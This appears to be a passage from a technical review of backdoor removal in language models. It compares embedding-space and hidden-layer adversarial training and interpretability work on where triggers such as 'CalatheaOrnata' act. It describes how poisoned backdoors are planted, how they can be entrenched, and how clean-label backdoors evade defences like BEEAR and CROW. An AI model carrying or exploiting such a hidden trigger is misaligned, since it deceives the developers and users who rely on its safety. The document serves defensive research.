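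The experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat is closer to the usual case. Each of its eight triggers was a NATO alphabet word, such as "bravo", and each response was a fixed nonsense sentence. Casper and colleagues ran it once with Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, and once with BeaverTails, whose responses are labeled for harm. They poisoned 25 examples per trigger and later fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples.

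Attacking layer 4 of 32 gave better trade-offs for backdoor removal than attacking the embeddings with Anthropic-HH, but the embedding attack gave better trade-offs with BeaverTails, even though the backdoors were the same. The hidden-layer attack still did better on BeaverTails at making the model forget harmful text that the team had also trained it on. A layer that works well for removing general bad behaviour may therefore not work well for removing a backdoor.

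These results measure the model's loss on the planted sentences, not the attack success rate. A higher loss means the model assigns those sentences a lower probability, but it might still produce them when the trigger is present.

In some runs the loss on the planted sentences fell, so the training had entrenched the backdoors. This happened with embedding attacks, hidden-layer attacks and random perturbations. The result for random perturbations complicates the explanation in *Sleeper Agents* that training on near misses makes a trigger detector stricter, because random perturbations don't search for near misses. Fine-tuning on clean data may sometimes be enough to entrench a backdoor. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, fine-tuned a backdoored Mistral-7B on 100 clean examples, and the backdoor's attack success rate rose from 92.3% to 99.5%. Neither team measured how the models responded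 to near misses, so it is unclear whether the entrenched backdoors became narrower.

The large gains for hidden-layer attacks came from image classification. The improvement in area was 68% greater than with pixel attacks when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% greater when the trigger was a feature that some images already contained. The attack was also applied near the end of the image network, whereas relatively early layers worked best in the language models. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Casper and colleagues wrote that LAT usually beats adversarial training on new attacks and clean data, but they didn't extend that comparison to backdoors.

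### Preference training with hidden-layer attacks

Sheshadri and colleagues reported much larger effects on backdoors. They used five language models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning human feedback. Each model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a keyword.

The developer in this experiment doesn't know the keyword and has only a rough idea of the bad behaviour. The training data paired harmless and harmful responses from a public dataset, and didn't include samples of what the backdoored models write when triggered. In the baseline, DPO trained each model to prefer the harmless response. In the other condition, an attack first perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful response, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbation. Both conditions also included preference training on helpfulness, without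 attacks.

A separate reward model scored the responses for safety, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives average scores for four of the five models. The prompts contain the trigger in every column except the last.

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
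| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Hidden-layer attacks clearly made preference training more effective, but the paper's conclusion that they were very successful at removing the backdoor "in all cases" is too strong. The trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points after training. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the gap between prompts with and without the trigger was about 8 points before training, and roughly half of it remained afterward. We can't tell from an average score whether such a model still complies with some requests or answers all of them a little less safely.

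Sheshadri and colleagues also trained models with a red team's attempts to reconstruct the triggers. With DPO alone, these guesses improved the scores of two of the four models in the table and barely changed the other two. They improved all four scores when LAT was added. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO with the guesses scored −12.7, and adding LAT raised the score to 2.4. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were usually less than 1 percentage point lower with LAT than with DPO alone, although one model that trained with the guesses lost 2.3 points.

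The backdoor experiment shows that adding targeted attacks at four layers helps compared with DPO alone, which involves no attack. It can't show that hidden layers are a better place to attack than embeddings, because it didn't test DPO with an embedding attack, which might have worked just as well.

The paper's jailbreak experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat compared refusal training that used only embedding attacks with refusal training that used both embedding and hidden-layer attacks. The combination was more robust on average. But training with embedding attacks alone had already reduced the success rate of each of six jailbreak methods to 4.3% or less, which left little room for improvement. Under a second automated grader, which counted more responses as harmful, the highest rate was 17.7%.

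The combination also had mixed effects on usefulness. The share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, fell from 0.622 to 0.586. The experiment suggests that the two attacks can complement each other against jailbreaks, but it doesn't show which is better alone, because no version used hidden-layer attacks without embedding attacks.

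### One perturbation for every prompt

In BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues compared activations with and without a trigger at layer 9 of several backdoored models. In each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. They reasoned that one perturbation, shared by all prompts, could imitate this movement even if the developer knew nothing about the trigger's wording.

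BEEAR alternates between finding this perturbation and training against it. Let *f* run the model up to layer 9 and *g* run the rest. For harmful requests *xᵢ*, with safe responses *yᵢ* and unwanted responses *ỹᵢ*, the attack searches for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_i\Big[L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)-L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

The attack starts from zero in every round and has no perturbation budget, so only the size and number of its steps restrict it. It changes the activations of just the last five tokens. The training step then holds *δ*\* fixed and updates the weights:

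$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_i L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta^{*}),\,y_i\big)+\frac1M\sum_j L\big(g(f(u_j)),\,r_j\big)$$

The sum on the left trains the model to respond safely despite the attack. The sum on the right preserves its normal responses *rⱼ* to ordinary requests *uⱼ*. Helpfulness collapsed without ordinary examples, but about 50 were enough to prevent this. The developer can't measure the success rate of an unknown trigger, so BEEAR stops when the model's helpfulness score settles.

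Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoors. Seven make Llama-2-7B models comply with harmful requests, and the eighth makes Mistral-7B write insecure code.

| Trigger | Position in the prompt | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase | End | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| "SUDO" | End | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| 12-token phrase | Start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| "SUDO" | Start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
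| 60-token paragraph | Start and end | 82.5% | 0% |
| "CalatheaOrnata" | End | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Another eight-token keyword | End | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| "Current year: 2024" | In the prompt | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

Two of these models came from the same set that Sheshadri and colleagues used. After BEEAR, one model's average safety score was 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without it, and the other's was 2.75 with it and 2.78 without it. The two papers used different test prompts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But BEEAR's small gaps suggest that the larger gaps after LAT come from a remaining backdoor rather than from the reward model giving lower scores to text with strange keywords.

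Helpfulness scores rose in all eight models after BEEAR, but some had started low because planting the backdoors had damaged the models. One model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, still below the original Llama-2-7B-chat's 6.37.

BEEAR changes only the end of the prompt, yet it works on triggers at the start. By layer 9, attention has had a chance to carry the trigger's effect to the last few tokens. A search for real tokens doesn't benefit from this. As a baseline, Zeng and colleagues used GCG to find a 12-token suffix that made the model comply with many different requests, then trained the model to refuse despite that suffix. This reduced the attack success rate to 6.6% when the real 12-token trigger was also at the end. When the trigger was at the start, the rate was still 79.2%, compared with 8.3% after BEEAR.

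The baseline trained on the same kind of safe responses as BEEAR, so refusal training alone can't explain BEEAR's success. The token search also took more than 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes. But this compares a hidden-layer attack with a text attack. An embedding attack also takes little compute, and it could perturb every token in the prompt rather than search for a suffix.

### What the layer sweep leaves out

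Zeng and colleagues also ran BEEAR separately at each layer from 1 to 31. They gave each run 15 rounds and recorded how soon the attack success rate fell below 25%. The best layer varied by model, but layers 9 to 12 generally worked well.

This is evidence that depth affects how well BEEAR works, but the sweep starts after the first transformer layer, so it doesn't test input embeddings. The 25% threshold also measures how quickly a layer gives partial success, and a layer that needs more rounds might remove the backdoor more thoroughly in the end.

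The settings may favour some depths as well. Zeng and colleagues don't describe adjusting the attack's step size for each layer. Vectors in the residual stream usually get longer with depth, so a step that suits layer 9 could be too large at layer 1 and too small at layer 25.

BEEAR's attack also changes only the last five tokens. In the earliest layers, a trigger at the start of the prompt has barely affected those tokens, so the attack has to produce the trigger's later effect from a different position in the prompt. CAT's attack can change every token in a request, so a poor result for BEEAR at layer 1 wouldn't show that CAT would fail.

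SANDE disabled a backdoor in Llama-2-7B with soft tokens that enter before the first layer, which is a reason not to extrapolate from the sweep. That backdoor produced a fixed insult, so it was probably easier to disable than one that makes the model comply with many kinds of harmful request.

BEEAR also depends on the developer knowing something about the bad output. For the seven backdoors that cause harmful compliance, the word "Sure" was enough. For the code backdoor, the developer used 1,000 examples of insecure code from the attacker's dataset. The attacker hadn't trained the model on them, but a real developer would be unlikely to have such a close match. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may work less well if the developer guesses the wrong kind of behaviour, for example by training against harmful compliance when the backdoor inserts particular web addresses. *Security in the Fine-Tuning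 Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a later backdoor that greatly weakens BEEAR.

### An embedding attack with a hidden-layer penalty

CROW mixes the two approaches, with an attack on the input embeddings and a training penalty on the hidden layers. Min and colleagues found that activations normally change smoothly from one layer to the next, but change more abruptly when a trigger activates a backdoor. Their method trains the model to keep these changes small. With *h* for the activation at token *t* and layer *l*, they measure inconsistency at each layer as

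$$L_{\text{cons}}^{(l)}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t^{(l)},\,h_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

and average it over the layers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss grows as the activations change direction.

For each batch, CROW takes one gradient step that moves every coordinate of the input embeddings by 0.1 in the direction that raises this loss. It then trains the model to be consistent under the perturbation and to predict clean text normally. The defender doesn't have to guess the bad output. The method needs only 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes on one A100 GPU, even for a 13-billion-parameter model.

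Min and colleagues also tested CROW with some of its parts removed. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-chat with four backdoors. Two make the model give negative or insulting replies, and two make it refuse ordinary requests. In each pair, one backdoor uses "BadMagic" as its trigger and the other uses three phrases together.

| Defence | Negative replies, one phrase | Negative replies, three phrases | Refusals, one phrase | Refusals, three phrases |
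|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 63.3% | 94.5% | 82.2% |
| Layer penalty without an attack | 1.6% | 3.2% | 49.0% | 18.8% |
| CROW | 0.5% | 2.1% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Embedding attack with embedding penalty | 2.6% | 9.3% | 98.0% | 30.2% |

The layer penalty alone accounts for much of the backdoor removal, but the embedding attack clearly helps with the two refusal backdoors. Min and colleagues report that giving the penalty slightly more weight reduced the 19.6% to below 3%.

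The bottom row tests something much weaker than embedding-space adversarial training, so it doesn't show that training at the embeddings fails. CAT trains the model to give a good response despite the attack, and this training affects every layer. This version of CROW only penalises the difference between the clean embeddings and their perturbed copies. The attack fixes the size of that difference, so the penalty has almost no effect on the later layers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean examples left the one-phrase refusal backdoor at 98.5%, about the same as the 98.0% in the table.

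*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tested BEEAR and CROW on the same backdoors in two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The backdoors were either dirty-label, where the attacker pairs the trigger with wrong responses during training, or clean-label, where the attacker adds the trigger to training examples whose responses are already correct. The table gives the range of attack success rates across three datasets.

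| Model | Defence | Dirty-label backdoors | Clean-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | BEEAR | 4.9–16.5% | 61.7–91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CROW | 5.8–14.6% | 63.1–92.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BEEAR | 7.8–19.7% | 66.8–92.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | CROW | 8.6–18.2% | 67.5–94.0% |

BEEAR and CROW never differed by more than 4 percentage points on the same backdoor. How the attacker had planted the backdoor made a far greater difference than which of the two defences was used. BEEAR, which attacks at layer 9, had no general advantage over CROW, which attacks at the embeddings. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attack depth, because CROW's penalty acts on the hidden layers.

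*AutoBackdoor* (2025) found that CROW performed poorly on backdoors whose bad output has no fixed form, such as biased recommendations.

### How the two kinds of training change refusal

Many of the backdoors above work by stopping a model from refusing harmful requests, so it matters whether training with embedding attacks and training with hidden-layer attacks affect refusal differently. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with embedding attacks, and one trained with attacks on layer 4. They trained the last two using Casper and colleagues' published code, with settings adapted for each method. None of the models had a planted backdoor.

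For each model, the team averaged the activations at layer 14 for 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a "refusal direction". The team removed that direction from the model's activations at every layer and token, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They also tried directions from the other models.

| Model | Its own direction removed | The original model's direction removed | The LAT model's direction removed |
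|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained with embedding attacks | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Trained with LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When Abbas and colleagues remove each model's own refusal direction, the model trained with embedding attacks seems much more robust, and they call it the strongest of the three on this test. But the same model refused only 13.7% of requests once they removed the LAT model's direction instead. It had seemed robust because the averaging method found a less effective direction in it, not because its refusal mechanism was sturdier. An attacker with access to the LAT model could use that model's more effective direction.

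The two trained models did about equally well when tested against the same direction. Their rates differed by 1.8 and 3.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for each rate extends 3 to 4 points either way. The paper's claim that LAT did notably worse than the original model against its own direction is also doubtful, since the intervals around 16.9% and 20.4% overlap.

Abbas and colleagues found a clearer difference in how the models represent refusal. They took the difference in activations between each harmful request and a harmless one, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, 54% in the original model and 49% in the model trained with embedding attacks. Attacking a hidden layer therefore changed the structure of refusal more than attacking the embeddings did. This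 change could make refusal easier to disable, because an attacker would need to remove fewer directions, but the experiment doesn't show whether the change also affects a backdoor.

### Depth is only one of the differences

The hidden-layer methods with the strongest results differ from Casper and colleagues' embedding attack in much more than where they add the perturbation. The table compares the attacks researchers have trained against to remove backdoors from language models.

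| | Casper and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues | BEEAR | CROW | SANDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attack enters | Embeddings, or layer 3 or 4 | Layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 | Layer 9 | Embeddings | Soft tokens beside the embeddings |
| What it aims for | Any departure from the right output | Harmful response over harmless one | Unwanted response over safe one | Inconsistent layers | Known bad response |
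| Shared between prompts | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limit on size | Many budgets tried | Separate L2 budget for each layer | None | 0.1 per coordinate | None |
| Positions | Not specified | Whole prompt | Last five tokens | Whole input | Added in front |
| Knowledge of the bad output | None | Examples of the same general kind | "Sure", or the attacker's kind of code | None | At least the first token |

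Targeting could explain part of the gap between the modest effects Casper and colleagues found and the large ones found later. In a jailbreak experiment on Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced their targeted attack with an untargeted one at the same layers. The resulting model resisted some jailbreaks about as well but was much less robust against GCG and against prompts that begin the model's answer for it. If the same is true of backdoors, a targeted embedding attack might do considerably better than the untargeted one in the direct comparison.

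Sharing one perturbation across prompts may matter as well. A trigger has to work on many prompts, so an attack that also has to work on many prompts is more likely to find the mechanism that the trigger uses. An attack on a single prompt can exploit some peculiarity of that prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that shared attacks could better target the main mechanisms behind bad behaviour, but they didn't test the idea. BEEAR and SANDE both use shared perturbations, BEEAR at layer 9 and SANDE at the input, and they reduced attack success to below 10% in their main experiments. They also both rely on knowing part of the bad output, so it isn't clear which feature explains the reduction.

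The best choice of token positions might depend on the layer. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) combined LAT with small learned corrections to a classifier's hidden states. The corrections worked best when they covered a window at the end of the input and avoided very late layers. This fits BEEAR's focus on the last few tokens, but it concerns robustness to attacks on classifiers rather than backdoor removal.

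Attacks labeled "LAT" can also perturb the embeddings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tested LAT against jailbreaks, with perturbations at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24. A good result for that version couldn't show which of the four layers was responsible.

BEEAR would be a convenient starting point for a fairer test because its formula works at any depth. A researcher could move the shared perturbation from layer 9 to the input embeddings and keep the unwanted responses, training data and number of rounds the same. They would need to tune the step size separately at each depth and try perturbing the whole prompt as well as the last five tokens. Testing the trained models on the true trigger and near misses would show whether either attack had removed the backdoor or only narrowed it to the exact trigger.

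## Where in the network does a backdoor's mechanism sit?

The best layer to attack depends partly on which layers implement the backdoor. The model has to detect the trigger, carry that information forward to the point where it predicts the next word, and produce the attacker's behaviour. These steps can happen in different layers. An attack on the embeddings has to go through the detection step, while an attack that enters after that step can bypass it.

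The tests that directly compared embedding and hidden-layer attacks date from 2024 and used models of about 7 billion parameters. Most of the evidence on where a backdoor's mechanism sits is from 2025 and 2026 and comes from other models, so comparing the two sets of results requires some care.

### Patching, ablation and probes

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on a prompt with the trigger and saves the activations. A second run uses a version in which the trigger no longer works, for example because random noise has replaced its embeddings. The researcher then repeats the second run with one saved activation pasted in. If the backdoor's behaviour returns, that activation carried what the behaviour needed. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* scores the result as

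$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}}\times 100\%$$

where *D* measures how strongly the model favours the backdoor's output over the normal one, and "clean" means the run with the working trigger. If *D* is 4 with the trigger, −6 without it and −1 after patching, the patch has recovered half the effect.

Patching the residual stream at one token position, layer by layer, shows the layer at which information from the trigger reaches that position. Patching the output of a single attention head or feed-forward (MLP) layer shows how much that component contributes.

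Ablation removes one component from the model while it processes a prompt with a working trigger, often by replacing the component's output with an average over other inputs. If the backdoor behaviour disappears, the model needed that component, but this doesn't show what the component does. It could recognise the trigger, carry the signal or help the model write fluent text.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations at one layer. It is most useful for studying how the model recognizes the trigger, because it can show that activations differ between prompts with and without the trigger, though not that the model uses the difference. A probe can also miss a signal that the model uses if the researcher trained the probe to detect something else.

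### Most models recognise the trigger early

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model so that a three-word phrase made it write toxic text. They then ablated its attention layers and MLPs one at a time. With the trigger present, the intact model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.29, so the backdoor was weak even before ablation. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the score to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the attention layer at the same depths left it at 0.25 or more, and ablating either component after layer 8 of 24 made little difference.

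Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the early MLPs and the embeddings of the trigger words matter most to the backdoor mechanism. To test this, they replaced two early MLPs in a clean GPT-2 with small matrices meant to imitate the backdoor. This raised the toxicity score on prompts with the trigger from 0 to 0.03, or to 0.06 when they also mixed part of a swear word's embedding into the trigger's. Both effects are in the expected direction but tiny. Patching was inconclusive in their toy models of 338,000 parameters because pasting in activations disrupted the models too much.

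Clearer evidence on trigger recognition comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One three-word Latin trigger makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real triggers with fake Latin ones of the same length in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They patched activations between runs with real and fake triggers and found that the trigger's information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

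In the 24-billion-parameter model this happened in layers 4 to 7, much as in the smaller models, even though the larger model has more layers. Recognition may therefore need a certain number of layers rather than a certain share of them. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception, as its information first appeared at an intermediate token and reached the trigger's last token only around layer 12.

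*Language-Switching Triggers* examined the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model more closely. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. The trigger's three words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and 70% of the time in reverse order. When the researchers shuffled the tokens across the words, the same heads had almost no effect. The model seems to recognise each word separately and then combine them, rather than requiring an exact match for the phrase.

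*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) found a similar order of events in an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Pieces of the trigger attended to each other in the first three layers, and the position that supplies the model's output attended strongly to the trigger in layers 7 to 12. However, attention patterns alone don't show cause and effect.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 40 language models with fixed phrases as triggers. Each probe used only the last token of a prompt to predict whether the backdoor was active. The probes were scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC at the best layer averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993, and performance generally stopped improving after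 layer 4 of 32.

In one version of the test, the clean prompts ended in the last word of the trigger. The probes on the input embeddings then did no better than chance, because the last token had the same embedding in both sets of prompts. This result doesn't show that the embeddings lack the information, since restoring the activations at all nine trigger positions in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model recovered nearly the whole effect from layer 0 onward.

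Reese and colleagues suggest that most of the learned trojan behaviour appears at layer 4. Their probes support a weaker claim, that by layer 4 the last position contains enough information to distinguish the full trigger from its final word. A clean model might well contain that information too, because attention combines neighbouring words in any text. They report no probes on clean models, which would have tested this.

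### Carrying the signal and producing the behaviour

In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the French signal then passes through more than 20 layers in which no MLP adds to it. Corrupting the last position at any layer stops the trigger from working, so the signal must be present at that position throughout. But probes trained to tell French from English classified the text as English through most of the middle and late layers. A developer who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

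*Language-Switching Triggers* proposes that the signal is orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French, but concedes that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is hardest to see. The corruption experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on that direction. The last MLP accounts for about 62% of the trigger's effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes another 22%, though with a large margin of error.

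The backdoor behaviour seems to rely on attention heads that the model already uses for ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing ordinary French or German text. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, while chance would produce almost no overlap. In the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the trigger heads were in the last third of the network. The heads for ordinary language were largely the same for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers.

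Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both with and without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. So for French, the overlap doesn't show that the backdoor depends on those heads.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to separate recognition of the trigger from control of the language switch in the same family of models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set, each with its own direction in activation space. The team called a feature a detector if it was active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They called it a causal handle if removing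 it stopped the switch of language, or if adding it caused the switch with no trigger in the prompt.

Features in the outputs of attention layers and MLPs often detected the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch in language. Features in the residual stream gave much more control over the output language. Adding one such feature at layer 15 made 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. The best result for German at that layer, with the same training data, was 7%, perhaps because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text.

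All three Gaperon papers come from the same group, and both triggers have the same form and the same kind of effect. Lasnier and colleagues say it is still an open question whether harmful backdoors reuse existing machinery in the same way.

### A backdoor whose critical layers changed

*Backdoor Collapse* provides evidence that a backdoor's mechanism can move after training. The paper ablates one attention head at a time by making it spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. In a Qwen2.5-7B model with the trigger "Current year 2024", the attack success rate depended most on heads in layer 18. After the paper's defence planted two dummy backdoors, the original backdoor's success rate depended most on layer 4, as did the success rates of the new backdoors.

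They found a similar change in a Llama-2-7B model whose trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", makes it comply with harmful requests. The table shows how much ablating a single head reduced the attack success rate, averaged over the heads in each layer.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting new backdoors | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
| After planting them | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

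Planting the new backdoors made the old trigger produce their harmless response, "What can I say". Layers 4, 6 and 7 may therefore contain a new mechanism that the old trigger activates, while the original mechanism stays where it was, unused. The paper instead describes the critical layers as migrating.

The size of the effects is also puzzling. In Gaperon no head contributed more than about 3%, whereas here ablating almost any head in layer 5 nearly eliminated the attack. Gibberish can't explain the drop, because the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. But the ablation might have made the model refuse more requests in general. Testing the ablated models on harmless requests would show whether this happened, but the paper reports no such test.

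### Sorting features by what activates them

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* classifies a backdoor's features by what activates them rather than by layer. The researchers ran a clean model and a poisoned one on prompts with and without the trigger. In three dirty-label backdoors in Gemma-2-9B, at least 86.6% of the shift toward the attacker's answer required both the poisoned weights and the trigger.

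They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that contributed most to the shift, typically 60 for each backdoor, and sorted them into four types. The table gives the average activation of one example of each type, followed by the type's share of all the top features across three models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger.

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Share in dirty-label backdoors | Share in clean-label backdoors |
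|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings. Dirty-label backdoors therefore tend to have more features of their own, while clean-label backdoors rely more on features the model also uses for normal text.

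The method probably reveals more about how the model produces the backdoor behaviour than about how it recognises the trigger. It ranks each feature by how much its direction directly raises the score of the attacker's answer. A feature that recognises the trigger but acts through later layers could therefore rank low, even if the backdoor depends on it.

The researchers also reset suspicious features to their values in a clean fine-tuned model, which reduced the attack success rate to 15.4% or less in every setting. This is good evidence that sparse autoencoder features can control a backdoor, but weaker evidence for the four types, because the researchers chose the features by how unusual their activations were, not by type.

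### What a successful attack shows about location

BEEAR generally worked well when it attacked layers 9 to 12. This doesn't show that the backdoor sits in those layers, because an attack can succeed at layers well after the one where the model detects the trigger. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, for example, has assembled its trigger by layer 7, but adding a feature at layer 15 still makes it produce French.

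Successful adversarial training at layer 9 shows that a perturbation there can cause the behaviour and that training can make the model resist it. Most of that resistance has to come from later layers, because the perturbation enters after layers 1 to 9 and they can't remove it. The model could learn this resistance without detecting the trigger at layer 9, and the perturbation might cause the behaviour without using the backdoor.

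*Backdoor Collapse* found that the original backdoor with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" depended most on heads in layers 5 and 11. BEEAR suppressed a Llama-2-7B backdoor with the same trigger by attacking layer 9. The residual stream carries the signal through every layer between 5 and 11, so an attack can work at a layer whose own heads matter little.

A failed attack is just as hard to interpret, because the attack's method can matter as much as its depth. Antoun and colleagues also added features at layer 26 of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. This produced French on at most 28% of prompts, even though the signal has to pass through that layer. At layer 15, features from a different type of autoencoder detected the trigger perfectly, yet adding them produced French only 2% of the time.

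A layer sweep measures where a defence can work, which patching does not. Two controls would make the sweep more informative about the backdoor. The first is to run the same sweep on a clean model. If the same layers work best there, they are probably the layers where refusal is easiest to override. The second is to patch the real trigger's activations into the same backdoored model, layer by layer, and compare the resulting curve with the sweep's.

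### Predictions for embedding and hidden-layer attacks

Suppose a model recognises the trigger in early layers and acts on it in late ones. An embedding attack then has to activate the trigger detector or find another route to the bad output. The embeddings contain all the trigger's information, so a suitable perturbation exists if the budget allows it, but the search may fail for the reasons the toy detector illustrated. A hidden-layer attack should have an advantage only if it is applied after the model has recognised the trigger, which in a model like the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon means from about layer 7 of 32. Attacks on very late layers should be less useful for training, because few layers remain that could learn to resist them.

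BEEAR's layer sweep fits this pattern, although its settings may also have favoured the middle layers. The direct comparison by Casper and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their hidden-layer attacks were applied early, at layer 3 or 4, and had no consistent advantage, as one would expect if the models were still assembling the trigger at that depth. But the triggers in Llama-2-7B were single words such as "bravo", which a model may recognise at an earlier layer than a nine-token phrase. If so, layer 4 was late enough and the advantage should have appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 together, so their results can't separate the effect of one layer from another.

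SANDE worked with soft tokens at the input, so embedding attacks may be able to get past the stage where the model recognizes the trigger, although the developer also had to know part of the bad response. The result also fits the idea that different triggers share the later stages of the backdoor mechanism. Training against the soft tokens could have blocked those shared stages and left the detector for the real trigger untouched.

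Depth can't explain every result. BEEAR and CROW both suppressed dirty-label backdoors far more than clean-label ones, although they act at different depths. A third defence, RepGuard, showed the opposite pattern. After RepGuard was applied to Llama-3.1-8B, dirty-label backdoors still succeeded 91.7% of the time on average, compared with 30.6% for clean-label ones. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* attributes the difference to how much each backdoor shares features with normal behaviour. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it by directly varying the amount of sharing.

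### Does "where" have one answer?

The mechanism's location probably depends on the kind of trigger. A rare word has its own embedding, which training can change, so the model can react to it from the first layer. If the trigger is a phrase, the model needs attention to combine its parts. The length-based triggers that Wen and colleagues studied contain no special word. When the researchers estimated how much each token contributed to the model's output, the high scores for an ordinary backdoor were concentrated on its trigger, "cf". For the length trigger, they fell on the tokens around and after the point where the text became long enough to activate the backdoor.

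The attacker's training method matters too. Reese and colleagues found that their best probes averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's training text put the target response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response came at a random later point. One possible reason is that they probed only the trigger's last token, and a model trained the second way doesn't have to prepare the response there. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in one of the attacks that *Backdoor Collapse* tested, can choose which layer to change.

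Even with the same trigger and data, a model may be able to learn a backdoor in several places. Lamparth and Reuel froze single MLPs in GPT-2 before training the model on the poisoned data. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 reduced the final toxicity score from 0.29 to 0.14. Freezing the one in layer 13, 16 or 22 reduced it to between 0.12 and 0.14, although layers after the eighth had hardly mattered in ablations of the original backdoored model. In the toy models, a weak backdoor formed even without the MLPs' contribution, but it took 50% more training.

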